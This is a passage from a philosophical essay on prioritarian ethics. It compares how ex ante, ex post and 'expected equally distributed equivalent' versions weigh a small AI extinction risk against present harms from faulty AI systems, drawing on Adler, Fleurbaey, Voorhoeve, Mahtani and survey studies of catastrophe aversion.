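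Prioritarians have a reason to count each of her units for more, but whether this makes up for their smaller number depends on f. With the square root it does not, and her death counts 65% as much as the other person's. With the logarithm the two deaths count equally, and with −1/x hers counts 2.3 times as much. These ratios are the same ex ante and ex post. Adler (2025), in *Risk, Death, and Well-Being*, proves a more general result about two people of the same age and with the same chances of survival, one of whom is better off by a fixed proportion in every period of life. The logarithm gives saving either person equal weight, while other functions of the same family favour the better-off person if they are less curved than the logarithm and the worse-off person if they are more curved.

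An extinction risk doesn't require a choice between rich and poor, but the weight given to each death still affects the total. If all eight billion people were at 30 and extinction would lower them to 15, a utilitarian would equate the risk with 12,000 harms instead of 28,000, because each person would have less well-being to lose. The logarithm figures in the table would not change, while the −1/x figures would rise to 16,000 ex post and 8,000 ex ante.

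Adler also reports a simulation with realistic incomes and death rates. He divided an American population into 25 groups by age and income and calculated the value of the same small reduction in each group's risk of dying this year. In the table, 1 is the value of that reduction for a 60-year-old in the poorest fifth.

| | Age 20, poorest fifth | Age 20, richest fifth | Age 60, richest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
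| Utilitarianism | 2.8 | 5.2 | 2.1 |
| Ex post, logarithm | 5.3 | 5.3 | 1.2 |
| Ex post, −1/x | 12.2 | 6.6 | 0.7 |

The logarithm removes nearly all of the utilitarian preference for saving the rich, and −1/x reverses it. Adler and colleagues found the same pattern for ex ante priority in their own simulation. They point out that the logarithm fits the widely held views that, in saving lives, the young should come first and income should make no difference.

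When a person's advantage lies only in the future, however, the two versions can give different results. Suppose two people's lives have gone equally well so far. Each would have a lifetime level of 35 if they died now, but otherwise one would reach 70 and the other 100. Ex post priority gives more weight to the death of the person who would reach 100, however strong the priority for the worse off, because both would be equally badly off if they died and she has more to lose. Ex ante priority with −1/x gives her death slightly less weight, at 0.39 harms against 0.43, because her expected level is so much higher.

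Here the ex post verdict looks harsh, since it favours the more fortunate of the two. Adler calls this feature "intuitively troubling" but argues that switching versions would not remove it. If both people were certain to die and the government could save only one, saving the person with the better future would leave one person at 35 and one at 100, while saving the other would leave one at 35 and one at 70. Anyone who thinks that it makes no difference who occupies which position, and that it is better if someone gains and nobody loses, must prefer the first result. Ex ante prioritarians agree about that choice, because it involves no uncertainty. They reverse the ranking only when the risk to each person is small, and it is hard to see why a smaller risk should have that effect.

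### How much curvature?

Much depends on f, but government practice offers little help in choosing it. Hammitt and Treich (2021), in *Fatality Risk Regulation*, note that regulators frequently use cost-benefit analysis, in which the value of reducing a person's risk depends on how much money she would give up for it. That value rises with wealth. Adler and colleagues observe in their 2013 paper that agencies almost always use one figure for everybody, because the public objects to giving the rich more protection. Neither version of prioritarianism supports a single figure in general, since both give different weights to people of different ages.

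A more direct method is to ask how much waste one would accept to help someone worse off. Adler supposes that a person in the richest fifth of Americans gives up a dollar of income and that some of it is lost on the way to a person in the middle fifth. A utilitarian approves of the transfer if at least 31 cents arrive, because a dollar does more good for people who have less. The minimum is 27 cents for a prioritarian who uses the square root, 23 cents for one who uses the logarithm, and 18 cents for one who uses −1/x. For a transfer from the middle fifth to the poorest fifth, the minimum is 53 cents for the utilitarian and 48, 44 and 37 cents for the three prioritarians, in the same order.

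These answers are too close together to help much in choosing a function. Hardly anyone is sure that 23 cents would be enough and 18 would not, yet that difference in curvature halves the number of harms that equal the extinction risk on the ex post version. The same test in units of well-being separates the functions better. If a person at 70 gives up one unit to help a person at 30, the transfer is worthwhile when at least 0.65 of a unit arrives with the square root, 0.43 with the logarithm, and 0.18 with −1/x. But this test is harder to answer, because people have much less practice judging units of lifetime well-being than judging dollars.

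Judgements about particular cases also conflict. Someone who thinks that income should make no difference to the value of a life has a reason to choose the logarithm, and so to equate the reference risk with 13,680 harms ex post or 9,870 ex ante. But a reader who is sure that Parfit's family belonged in the city needs a function more curved than the logarithm, unless she thinks his figures are too rough to rely on. The exchange rates under −1/x are a reason not to choose a function as curved as that. Even ex post, they make one person's fall from 30 to 20 worse than another's fall from 70 to 35, which many people who want to give priority to the worse off would think excessive.

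### Where the scale begins

The results also depend on which life is assigned level zero. This choice doesn't affect utilitarian comparisons between outcomes that contain the same people, because adding ten to everyone's level leaves every difference between levels unchanged. But a weighting function such as −1/x depends on the levels themselves. On a scale whose zero lies ten units lower, the same lives have levels of 80 and 45 instead of 70 and 35, and the disadvantaged fall from 40 to 30 instead of from 30 to 20. With −1/x, the reference risk then equals 9,330 harms ex post and 5,250 ex ante, instead of 6,860 and 3,430. With the zero ten units higher than in the reference case, the figures are 3,730 and 1,560.

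The ex post figure is larger on all of these scales, because the proof used only the fact that f is concave. But the logarithm gives equal weight to the deaths of the poor person and the better-off person only on the original scale, where death halves both people's levels. If the zero is ten units lower, death takes the poor person from 40 to 25 and the better-off person from 80 to 45, and the poor person's death has only 82% of the weight of the other's.

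Adler accepts that there is no "natural" zero point and asks only that anyone who uses such a function state how they chose one. In his simulation, zero is a life of any length on $1,000 a year, which is close to the World Bank's line for extreme poverty. That is a sensible choice for a study of American regulation, but it is less suitable for a danger that threatens everyone alive. Some people live on less and would have negative well-being levels, for which none of the three functions gives a usable weight.

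The problem is most acute for infants. The newborn's death equalled 59 harms because her level of 1 was so close to zero. If the zero were ten units lower, she would end at 11, and her death would equal about nine harms. If it were one unit higher, she would end at zero, where both −1/x and the logarithm fall to minus infinity. An ex post prioritarian would then have to prefer the slightest reduction in her risk of death to protecting any number of disadvantaged people. The same difficulty arises in Adler and colleagues' 2013 model, because economists often set the well-being of a person who dies at zero. Ex post priority then requires a function with a finite value at zero, such as the square root.

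## Does it matter whether the victims of present harms can be named in advance?

Whether the victims can be named in advance matters to ex ante priority but not to ex post priority. The calculations so far assumed that the government knows whom a present harm will strike. With AI, it usually knows less. An engineer who has measured a system's error rate can predict how many people it will wrongly accuse, but not which ones.

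Suppose a million disadvantaged people each have a well-being of 30, and a faulty system will lower exactly 10,000 of them to 20. If the government knows who the victims will be, those 10,000 people each face a certain loss of ten units. If it can't tell the million apart, each person faces a 1% chance of that loss, which lowers their expected well-being from 30 to 29.9. Either way, 10,000 people end up at 20 and 990,000 stay at 30.

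Ex post prioritarianism depends only on how well off people end up, so each victim still counts as a loss of f(30) − f(20). An ex ante prioritarian who doesn't know the victims' names counts a million people whose prospects are slightly worse. As with extinction, every unit of well-being at stake gets the weight of the first unit lost, so when each person's chance of harm is small, the loss per victim is about 10 · f′(30). If f is the square root function, the loss per victim falls from 1.005 to 0.913.

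The weight of an expected death from extinction doesn't change. With the square root, it is still 2.09 ex ante and 2.45 ex post. The table shows the resulting exchange rates, in expected deaths per present harm, and adds a more serious harm that lowers its victims from 30 to 10.

| Harm and function | Ex ante, named | Ex ante, unnamed | Ex post, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 to 20, square root | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
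| 30 to 20, logarithm | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| 30 to 20, −1/x | 2.33 | 1.56 | 1.17 |
| 30 to 10, square root | 1.11 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| 30 to 10, logarithm | 2.20 | 1.33 | 1.58 |
| 30 to 10, −1/x | 9.33 | 3.11 | 4.67 |

When nobody knows the victims' names, ex ante prioritarianism still favours the present victims more than ex post prioritarianism does if the harm is the milder one, though by less than before. If the harm is the graver one, it favours them less. Suppose a system will take 8,800 people from 30 to 10, and the government can either fix it or remove the one-in-a-million extinction risk. With the square root, an ex post prioritarian fixes the system, since 8,470 such harms are enough to equal the risk. For an ex ante prioritarian, the number is 7,230 if she knows the names and 9,170 if she doesn't, so she fixes the system in the first case and removes the extinction risk in the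 second.

The reversal happens because ex ante priority now discounts both dangers, and the order depends on which discount is larger. For all three functions, the size of the discount depends only on the share of a person's well-being that is at stake. Extinction takes half, from 70 to 35. A harm that takes less than half gets a smaller discount than extinction, so ex ante priority still favours its victims more than ex post priority does. For people at 30, this reverses when the harm would leave them below 15, because it then takes more than half and gets the larger discount. Moving the zero of the scale ten units lower would change the shares and shift this boundary to 12.5.

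When victims cannot be named in advance, the ex ante weight of their harms therefore drops most for those who are worst hit. With the square root, it drops by 9% for a fall to 20 and by 21% for a fall to 10. With −1/x, it drops by a third and two thirds respectively. An unnamed fall to 10 counts exactly twice as much as an unnamed fall to 20, because it is twice as large, which is how a utilitarian would compare them. Ex ante priority still favours the exposed group over the rest of the world, since its members start at 30. But within the group it gives no extra weight to the people who end up lowest, which is awkward for a view that began from concern for the worst off.

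Knowing the names is only the extreme case of knowing something about who is at risk. If the government could narrow the victims of the graver harm down to a group in which everyone had an even chance of it, the ex ante exchange rate with the square root would be 0.96, slightly above the ex post rate. The order reverses only when each person's chance is below about 42%. Better data about who is exposed can therefore change an ex ante ranking even if the data change nothing about how many people suffer or how badly. (Whether the advice should shift as names become known is a further difficulty for ex ante priority.)

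Thomas Schelling remarked in 1968 that the public will pay far more to rescue known people in great danger than to prevent anonymous deaths later, even when prevention would save more lives. *Assessing risky social decisions* (Fleurbaey 2006) treats this preference mainly as another dispute between the ex ante and ex post views. A rescue removes a large risk from a few people with terrible prospects, while prevention slightly reduces the risk to everyone else. If both save the same expected number of lives, the rescue is better on an ex ante approach because it leaves expected well-being less unequal. On an ex post approach, the aim is to minimise the number of deaths, so prevention is better when it saves more lives. By the same reasoning, an ex ante prioritarian has more reason to help a claimant who has already received a false debt notice than to audit the next system before it sends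 any out.

### Deciding as one would with full information

The strongest argument for ignoring whether victims can be named in advance comes from Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*. They start with a decision the US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel that advises on preventive medicine, faced in 2009: whether to recommend a mammogram every two years to all women in their forties. Screening imposes small to moderate harms through the initial and follow-up tests, but it also finds some cancers early, which greatly helps the women who have them. The Task Force judged that for each woman the expected harms modestly exceeded the expected benefits, and it recommended against routine screening.

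That reasoning follows ex ante Pareto. But the Task Force could also foresee that without routine screening, more women in the group would die early from cancers that doctors had missed. Those women would be among the worst off, although nobody could say which women they would be.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve imagine two ten-year-olds, Adam and Bill, who will go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, treats them. Full sight has a value of 1, a considerable visual impairment 0.8, and a severe one 0.65. One medicine leaves both children at 0.8. A second restores one child's sight completely and leaves the other at 0.65, with each child equally likely to be fully cured. The second medicine gives each child an expected value of 0.825, so ex ante Pareto favours it.

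If Teresa knew which child would be left at 0.65, she would choose the equal medicine, whether that child was Bill or Adam, because she cares enough about the worse-off child to give up some total benefit. It has to be one of them, so she already knows what she would choose with full information. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve conclude that she should choose the equal medicine now. Their principle is that if you would rightly rank two options the same way whatever the facts turned out to be, you should rank them that way before you know the facts.

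Teresa might defend the risky medicine by telling each child that a guardian who cared only about him, and had the same information she had, would have picked it. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve answer that such a guardian would agree only out of ignorance. A better guardian would know how the medicine would turn out for the child. If each of the two children had a guardian like that, Teresa can be sure that one of the guardians would object, even though she can't tell which.

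With these values, the verdict on Adam and Bill requires rather strong priority for the worse off. Of the three weighting functions, only −1/x favours the equal medicine when applied to the values directly. If the severe impairment had a value of 0.61 instead, all three functions would favour the equal medicine, even though the risky one would still give each child a higher expected value, 0.805.

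An AI system can pose the same choice. Suppose the police could install facial recognition in a district of 100 people, all at level 30. Safer streets would raise everyone's level by 0.22, but the system would misidentify exactly one resident, whose arrest would lower her level by 20. Each resident's expected level would rise to 30.02. Using the square root, the district's ex ante score would rise from 547.7 to 547.9, so an ex ante prioritarian would install the system. But whoever the victim turned out to be, 99 people would be at 30.22 and one at 10.22. That outcome scores 547.4, which is lower than the score without the system, so a prioritarian who follows the full-information principle would refuse.

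The argument is simplest when the chooser knows what the final distribution will be but not who will occupy which place in it. But she only needs to know that the same option would be best in every case. If the system might misidentify either one resident or three, she can still infer that she would reject it either way. *Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey 2009) describes a change in climate that will badly harm either the tropics or the high latitudes and benefit the other, leaving a much worse distribution in both cases. If the chances balance out so that nobody's expected well-being falls, an ex ante approach counts the change as harmless, even though everyone can see that it will do harm.

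Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve are more cautious about the actual mammogram decision. Women would choose whether to attend, and doctors act partly as their agents, so it would be wrong to advise a woman to attend if doing so was bad for her in expectation. Their argument applies more directly to a decision about resources. If officials moved money from services that modestly benefit every woman to better equipment with fewer false alarms, screening might no longer be a burden in expectation. The lost services might still leave every woman's overall prospects slightly worse, but fewer women would die early, so officials responsible for distributing health fairly could have reason to approve the change.

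The medical judgement has since changed. The US Preventive Services Task Force's *Breast Cancer* (2024) recommends screening every two years from age 40 to 74, citing models in which starting at 40 instead of 50 prevents about 1.3 more deaths per 1,000 women screened over a lifetime. The Task Force now finds that screening women in their forties has a moderate net benefit; it did not adopt the philosophers' argument. The mammogram case therefore still illustrates the conflict, based on the evidence of 2009.

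### Names and fair chances

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve extend their principle to say that if you would be indifferent between two options whatever the facts turned out to be, you should be indifferent now. Suppose one medicine will certainly leave Bill at a well-being of 0.65 and Adam at 1, while another will leave one of them at 0.65 and the other at 1, depending on a coin toss. Only with the first can we name the worse-off person in advance. If only final well-being matters, and it makes no difference who occupies which position, the two medicines are equally good, but an ex ante prioritarian prefers the second.

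Fleurbaey reaches the same conclusion with a device that selects the winner of a prize and has the winner's name written on it. An impartial judge would make the same assessment whether the name was Ann's or Bob's, so she has no reason to change it if she can't read the name. A tossed coin is such a device, because the way it leaves the hand settles who wins. Ann and Bob may each believe they have an even chance until it lands, but the loser's hopes and the winner's fears are false.

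Many people will still feel that tossing a coin is fairer than giving Ann the prize, and Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve allow for this. If an equal chance has value only because it rules out favouritism, a chooser known to be impartial does not need to provide one. But if having had a fair chance makes an unequal outcome less unfair, the description of the outcome should include that chance. Teresa can then ask whether a severe impairment is morally less bad when the child who has it had an even chance of full sight, and she can answer without knowing which child that will be.

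So fairness could justify giving unnamed victims somewhat less weight than named ones. But it gives little support to the discounts in the table, because those depend on the curvature of f and the size of the loss, not on how the risk came about. A faulty benefits system also isn't a fair lottery, because it exposes people who claim benefits to harm and spares those who don't need them. An equal chance of injury within the disadvantaged group doesn't make up for that.

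### Does the argument reach extinction?

Whether the victims can be named in advance does not matter, at least not directly. Suppose the government must choose between removing the extinction risk and protecting 12,000 people from a fall from 30 to 20. It would remove the risk if it knew that extinction would otherwise happen, but it would protect the 12,000 if it knew that extinction would not happen, because removing the risk would then achieve nothing. The principle therefore does not settle the choice, since what the government would choose with full information depends on a fact it doesn't have.

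Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve say that their argument does not apply when everyone's outcomes are perfectly correlated, and extinction comes close to that. Fleurbaey calls such dangers macro risks. In a micro risk, the overall distribution is known and the only unknown is who will get which outcome, so an impartial judge already has all the information that matters to her. Under a macro risk, she lacks some of that information, because she doesn't know whether eight billion people will end up at 70 or at 35.

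The argument does settle how to count present harms that compete with the extinction risk. Replacing named victims with unnamed ones doesn't change the final distribution, whether or not extinction happens, so by the indifference principle it should make no difference. That rules out the ex ante figures for unnamed victims, 0.44 and 0.87 with the square root. The argument leaves open whether to weigh extinction by the fall from 70 to 35, as ex post priority does, or by the slight drop in everyone's expected well-being. Someone who chooses the second gets the ex ante figures for named victims, 0.48 and 1.11, for unnamed victims too. She is no longer an ex ante prioritarian, but her position is coherent. Fleurbaey's expected equally distributed equivalent, the third version of prioritarianism, gives almost exactly these figures in the reference case.

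### The person who will be misidentified

An ex ante prioritarian could keep ex ante Pareto, which still seems to favour facial recognition in the district of 100 people. But Mahtani (2017), in *The ex ante pareto principle*, argues that the principle isn't fully defined, because a person's prospects can depend on how we refer to her.

The idea goes back to the philosopher Gottlob Frege. The Greeks called the planet Venus Hesperus when it appeared in the evening and Phosphorus when it appeared in the morning. Someone who didn't know the two were the same could be confident that Hesperus was overhead and doubt that Phosphorus was. Probabilities in policy choices mostly express what the decision-maker believes, so they can also differ between two descriptions of the same thing.

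Suppose one of the 100 residents is called Rosa. The police chief thinks there is a 1% chance that the system will misidentify her, so her expected level with the system is 30.02. He is also certain that the system will misidentify exactly one person, and the expected level of "the person who will be misidentified" is 10.22. If that person is Rosa, she has good prospects under the first description and terrible prospects under the second. The chief has made no mistake, since he doesn't know that both descriptions refer to her.

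He can refer to the other 99 residents by their place in an alphabetical list that leaves out the victim, which gives each of them an expected level of 30.22. The system improves everyone's prospects when he identifies the residents by name, but it makes one person's prospects much worse when he uses the new descriptions. Ex ante Pareto recommends the system in the first case and gives no ranking in the second, even though the people and the evidence are the same.

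The ex ante prioritarian formula has the same defect, since it also starts from each person's expected well-being. It gives the system a score of 547.9 using names and 547.4 using the alternative descriptions, compared with 547.7 for leaving things alone. The exchange rates also change: a fall from 30 to 10 counts as 0.87 expected deaths if the people at risk are identified by name, and as 1.11 if each victim is identified by her place on the future list of victims. An ex ante prioritarian therefore needs a reason to prefer names before she can say that anonymity reduces the weight of a harm.

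*Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle*, a later paper of Mahtani's, answers the objection that "the person who will be misidentified" is an artificial label and that only real names count. Anyone can give a name to whoever fits a description, and the decision-maker might know a great deal about a person under an odd description and almost nothing about her under her name. Requiring labels that refer to the same person in every possibility doesn't help either. "George Orwell" and "Eric Blair" are both proper names for one man, but someone who isn't sure of that has to consider a possibility in which they belong to two.

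Mahtani considers two ways to complete the principle. In the first version, an option is better if it improves everyone's prospects under at least one set of descriptions that covers each person exactly once. This version amounts to utilitarianism in almost every realistic case, because one can nearly always find descriptions, based on some irrelevant uncertainty such as the roll of a die, under which everyone expects an equal share of the total. The option with the larger total is then better for everyone. Mahtani prefers the second version, in which an option must improve everyone's prospects under every such set of descriptions. Facial recognition fails this test because it worsens the prospects of "the person who will be misidentified". An ex post prioritarian can therefore reject the system without violating this version of the principle.

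The repair has a drawback, which Bovens (2024) illustrates in *The Reflection Principle and the Ex-Ante Pareto Principle* with two patients and one dose of medicine. Splitting the dose would do almost nothing for either patient, so tossing a coin for the whole dose seems clearly better, and each patient would want the toss. But if we use the name "Ms Unlucky" for whichever patient will lose the toss, she would get a tiny benefit from half a dose and gets nothing from the toss, so the repaired principle no longer supports the toss. Mahtani (2024), in *Replies to commentators*, agrees that her version settles fewer cases than one might expect, but replies that the old version is incoherent and so can't be kept. Gustafsson and Kacper Kowalczyk defend the original principle in *Ex Ante Pareto and the Opaque-Identity Puzzle* (2025). Bovens's example does show that the repaired principle leaves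 something out, since the coin toss looks right for exactly the reason that made ex ante Pareto attractive. But it doesn't show which descriptions the original principle should have used.

None of this affects how ex ante priority weighs extinction in the reference case. All eight billion people are at 70 without extinction and at 35 with it, so their prospects are the same under any description. For the same reason, ex post priority can still conflict with the repaired version of ex ante Pareto when everyone shares a risk. Mahtani's example compares a gamble, in which Harry and Ian have even odds of both getting 9 or both getting 0, with a certain 4 for each. The gamble gives each of them an expected 4.5 however one refers to them, so the repaired principle favours it. An ex post prioritarian who uses the square root prefers the certain 4, because its root is 2 and the gamble's average root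 is 1.5.

The conflict may disappear again once people's levels differ, as they do in any real population. Mahtani gives Martha the choice that Harry and Ian faced and adds Neil, who is at 15 whatever happens. The gamble seems better for Martha and no worse for Neil. But the person who is Neil if the gamble succeeds and Martha if it fails has an expected level of 7.5 with the gamble and 9.5 without it, so the repaired principle doesn't rank the two options. Anyone who thinks that Neil's presence can't affect what is best for Martha will suspect, as Bovens does, that the repair weakens the principle too much.

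## Is it worse if everyone dies together?

Neither standard version of prioritarianism treats it as worse if everyone dies together. If each of the eight billion people in the reference case faces an independent one-in-a-million chance of dying from some AI failure, such as a medical system error or a self-driving car crash, about 8,000 people will almost certainly die. The standard deviation is about 89, and the chance that everybody dies is one in a number with 48 billion zeros. The shared extinction risk also amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, but it will most probably kill nobody. The two dangers are equally bad under both ex ante and ex post prioritarianism, because each version adds up values that depend only on each person's own chances.

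### Myerson's two people

The economist Roger Myerson gave the simplest case in 1981. Two people each have an even chance of a well-being of 1 or 0. A coin toss gives them the same level in one prospect and different levels in the other.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Shared fate, first person | 1 | 0 |
| Shared fate, second person | 1 | 0 |
| Opposite fates, first person | 1 | 0 |
| Opposite fates, second person | 0 | 1 |

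With the square root, both prospects score 1.41 ex ante and 1 ex post. An egalitarian would prefer the shared fate, since it guarantees equality.

The prioritarian is indifferent because of anteriority, the principle that two prospects are equally good if each person has the same probability of reaching each level of wellbeing under both. McCarthy counts anteriority as part of what prioritarianism means, because preferring one of Myerson's prospects to the other seems to depend on comparing people with one another, which Parfit's view excludes.

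This is open to doubt, because Parfit's lecture does not discuss risk and the separability principle for outcomes doesn't imply anteriority. A prioritarian could score each outcome by g(f(w₁) + … + f(w_N)), where g is any strictly increasing function, and then average the scores over outcomes. Changing g would change her attitude to risk but not her ranking of outcomes. Ex post priority is the special case in which g leaves the sum unchanged.

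Fleurbaey has also pointed out that only the shared fate offers a chance that nobody ends up badly off, and that one can care about this without comparing people. But the shared fate is also the only option in which both people might end up badly off. Someone who prefers it needs a reason to give the first possibility more weight than the second.

### The third version

The expected equally distributed equivalent, or EEDE, supplies such a reason. It scores a prospect as

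E[f⁻¹((f(w₁) + f(w₂) + … + f(w_N)) / N)],

where f⁻¹ undoes f. If f is the square root, one averages everybody's square roots in an outcome and squares the result. For one person at 80 and another at 20, the average root is 6.71 and its square is 45. The outcome is therefore just as good as one in which both are at 45, and the shortfall from their average of 50 is the cost of the unequal distribution. Finally, one takes the expectation of these levels over the possible outcomes. In Myerson's case, the shared fate scores 0.5 and the opposite fates 0.25.

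Fleurbaey reached this kind of rule from three conditions that sound modest. First, an option that leads to a better outcome whatever happens must be better, a condition that ex ante prioritarianism violates. Second, if people are as well off as each other in every possible outcome, an option that raises their expected well-being must be better. Ex post prioritarianism violates this condition. Third, when there is no risk, an option that is better for everyone must be better.

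The third requirement, with a continuity condition, guarantees that for every outcome there is an equal distribution that is just as good. By the first requirement, replacing each outcome of a prospect with that distribution makes the prospect no better or worse. Everybody then faces the same gamble, and under the second requirement we rank such gambles by the level each person can expect, which is the EEDE score. The argument leaves open how much priority the worse off should get. Even utilitarianism satisfies the requirements, because a utilitarian's equally good level is the average.

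When the final distribution of well-being is known in advance and the only uncertainty is who will end up at which level, the equivalent level is the same in every outcome. Choosing the option with the highest equivalent level then means choosing the one with the highest sum of f, as an ex post prioritarian would. When everyone is equally well off in each outcome, the equivalent level is everyone's actual level, so EEDE maximises expected well-being and agrees with ex ante Pareto.

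In Carlie and Dave's earlier gamble, a coin toss left one of them at 80 and the other at 20. EEDE values this gamble at 45, so it ranks a certain 49 for each of them higher, as ex post priority did. If the coin instead left both at 80 or both at 20, EEDE would value the gamble at 50 and rank it above the certain 49, while ex post priority would still rank it below.

### A discount for dying together

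In the reference case, extinction lowers the equally distributed equivalent from 70 to 35. That is a loss of 35 units per expected death, the same as for a utilitarian. A scattered death is worse, equivalent to a loss of 41 units spread evenly over the population. This is because the death lowers the sum of square roots by 2.45, while taking one unit of well-being from somebody at 70 lowers it by 0.0598. By the same calculation, a disadvantaged person's fall from 30 to 20 is as bad as an evenly spread loss of 16.8 units. The table gives the results for all three functions, with exchange rates in expected deaths per certain harm.

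| | Cost of a shared death | Cost of a scattered death | Cost of a certain harm | Exchange rate, shared | Exchange rate, scattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square root | 35 | 41.0 | 16.8 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Logarithm | 35 | 48.5 | 28.4 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| −1/x | 35 | 70.0 | 81.7 | 2.33 | 1.17 |

The exchange rates for shared extinction equal the ex ante rates for named victims, and the rates for scattered deaths equal the ex post rates. But EEDE gives the same rate whether or not anyone can name the victims of the present harm, because naming them doesn't change the distribution. It is the only one of the three versions that neither discounts unnamed victims nor adds weight to the loss of 35 units when everyone suffers it together.

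These figures assume a society that is otherwise equal and in which the scattered deaths and present harms affect only a small share of people. If a disaster instead kills a fraction q of the population, the loss per death with the square root is about 41 − 6q, or 38 when half the world dies. EEDE also counts it as a further loss if extinction leaves its victims unequal. Suppose again that one person in twenty is a newborn whom extinction would leave at 1. With −1/x, the risk is then as bad as about 5,590 present harms under EEDE, compared with about 3,600 under ex ante prioritarianism and 30,200 under ex post prioritarianism.

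Fleurbaey works out the same pattern for a hazard that threatens two people, each with an even chance of dying. With the levels of the reference case, the square root, and no one else in the population, the loss under EEDE is 19 if exactly one of them is sure to die, 18.25 if their risks are independent, and 17.5 if they live or die together. The hazard that is certain to kill is the worst, which is easy to accept because the other two might kill nobody. It is harder to accept that a hazard that kills everyone or no one is the least bad.

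Fleurbaey calls the intuition that it is worse if everyone dies together an illusion. He thinks people find catastrophes especially bad because a disaster for one generation may threaten the next, whereas his calculation already includes everyone who matters. But extinction does threaten later generations, and the reference case leaves out that threat, so the intuition may be a sound response to it.

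### Are people averse to catastrophes?

Regulators have often assumed that it is worse if many people die together. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote in 1975 that the public seemed more willing to accept many small accidents than rare severe ones, even when the small ones did much more harm in total. Several European countries set a limit on how often accidents of each size may happen. Such a limit reflects an aversion to catastrophes if it falls proportionally faster than the death toll rises, for example if an accident with a hundred times as many deaths must be ten thousand times rarer.

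The legal scholar Cass Sunstein took a similar view of a case much like this one. He compared a one-in-a-million chance that 200 million people die, an even chance that 400 die, and the certain death of 200. Each option has 200 expected deaths, but he would give priority to the first because he thinks losing 200 million people is more than a million times as bad as losing 200.

Most survey respondents don't seem to think it is worse for people to die together. In *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, Rheinberger and Treich (2016) call one danger more catastrophic than another if it has the same expected number of deaths but a more spread-out distribution of possible death tolls. They list 19 results from studies of how people judge such dangers. Thirteen favoured the more catastrophic option, three favoured the less catastrophic one, and three were mixed. Sunstein's own survey, which included death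 tolls of up to 200 million, is among the thirteen.

The clearest evidence comes from questions that vary only whether people die together. In 1995, Jones-Lee and Loomes asked 222 people whether 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident on the London Underground would be worse than the same number in separate accidents. Twenty per cent said the single accident would be worse, and 67% said the separate accidents would be. Carlsson and colleagues surveyed members of the Swedish public in 2012 and found that they also preferred preventing frequent accidents with one death to preventing rare large ones. Public administrators who answered the same survey split evenly, with about 40% on each side.

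Other results are weaker evidence than they seem. In a 1980s study by Keller and Sarin, a public health officer has too little serum for 100 islanders. Equal doses would leave each islander with an independent 10% chance of dying, while giving half of them larger doses would leave that half with a 5% chance and the rest with 15%. All but one of the 53 subjects chose equal doses. Rheinberger and Treich count this as accepting a more catastrophic risk, which it is by their definition. But the variance of the death toll is 9 with equal doses and 8.75 with unequal doses, and it is hard to believe that anyone responded to so small a difference. The subjects surely chose equal doses because they were fair. Their separate answers about which option was fairer matched their choices almost perfectly.

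Behind this example is a conflict, proved by Ralph Keeney in 1980, between sharing independent risks equally and avoiding multiple deaths. If two people face independent risks that add up to 100%, dividing the risk equally gives a 25% chance that both die. Putting all of it on one person removes that chance but makes her death certain. Anyone who wants above all to avoid multiple deaths therefore has a reason to concentrate independent risks on a few people, who in practice might well be the disadvantaged. The conflict does not arise for a risk like extinction, because everyone already faces it equally and either everyone dies or no one does.

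The wording of a question can reverse most people's answer. In Tversky and Kahneman's problem, a disease is expected to kill 600 people, and the choice is between 400 deaths for certain and a gamble with a one-in-three chance that nobody dies and a two-in-three chance that all 600 do. When the options were described in terms of deaths, 22% of people chose the certain result, compared with 72% when they were described in terms of lives saved. When Druckman later described the options in terms of both, 43% chose the certain result.

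People's attitudes to large accidents also depend on the kind of danger. Itaoka and colleagues found aversion to catastrophes in choices about nuclear power, where respondents attended to how many people an accident would kill and largely ignored how likely it was. Rheinberger found the opposite for road accidents. His respondents weighted d deaths in one accident roughly as d to the power 0.84, so 100 deaths in one accident counted about as much as 48 deaths in separate accidents. Some of them explained that they held the authorities responsible for a series of small accidents but regarded a rare large one as bad luck. This doesn't make the deaths in a large accident any less bad, though it may be a reasonable view about blame.

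Rheinberger's figure also tells us little about extinction. Applied to eight billion deaths, it would make the one-in-a-million risk equal to only about 208 separate deaths instead of 8,000. That number is unreliable because he derived his figure from choices about a handful of road deaths a year. But it does show that the attitude in the surveys differs from the one in EEDE, which would equate the same risk with 6,830 separate deaths using the square root and 4,000 using −1/x. People find it hard to feel the difference between one large number of deaths and another, which psychologists call numbing. EEDE's discount has nothing to do with numbing, so surveys that reflect numbing don't support the discount.

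All these choices were hypothetical, and most involved fewer than 1,000 lives. Experiments with real money are better controlled but less relevant to extinction. Friedl and colleagues found in 2014 that people would pay more to insure against losses that strike them separately than against losses that strike everyone together, which suggests that a shared loss bothers them less. In a game where one player chose risks for two, López-Vargas found that players took more risk when both would get the same result, but two earlier experiments had found no such effect. The evidence gives little reason to think that most people are averse to catastrophes as such, and even less to think that they would find extinction less bad than scattered deaths.

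### People who face no risk

EEDE has a drawback that the two standard versions avoid, which is that its ranking of a risk can depend on people whom the risk does not affect. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2013), in *Inequality aversion and separability in social risk evaluation*, imagine that Robinson wants to climb a tree while Friday is on the other side of the island, unaffected by the choice. Suppose that Robinson would be at 49 if he stayed on the ground, and that climbing gives him even chances of 100 and 4. If he were alone, EEDE would favour climbing, because his expected well-being would be 52. With the square root and Friday at 1, EEDE still favours climbing, by 16.25 to 16. With Friday at 4, it favours staying on the ground, by 20.25 to 20.

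One might want to repair this by requiring that when some people share an equal risk and everyone else is unaffected and certain of their level, the option with the higher expected well-being for those at risk is better. Fleurbaey showed that the requirement leaves no room for priority to the worse off. A version of his proof, with levels chosen to suit all three weighting functions, uses these options:

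| | Heads | Tails | Expected well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure option, Ann and Bob each | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Ann gambles alone, Ann | 40.1 | 0.1 | 20.1 |
| Ann gambles alone, Bob | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Shared gamble, Ann and Bob each | 29.9 | 9.9 | 19.9 |

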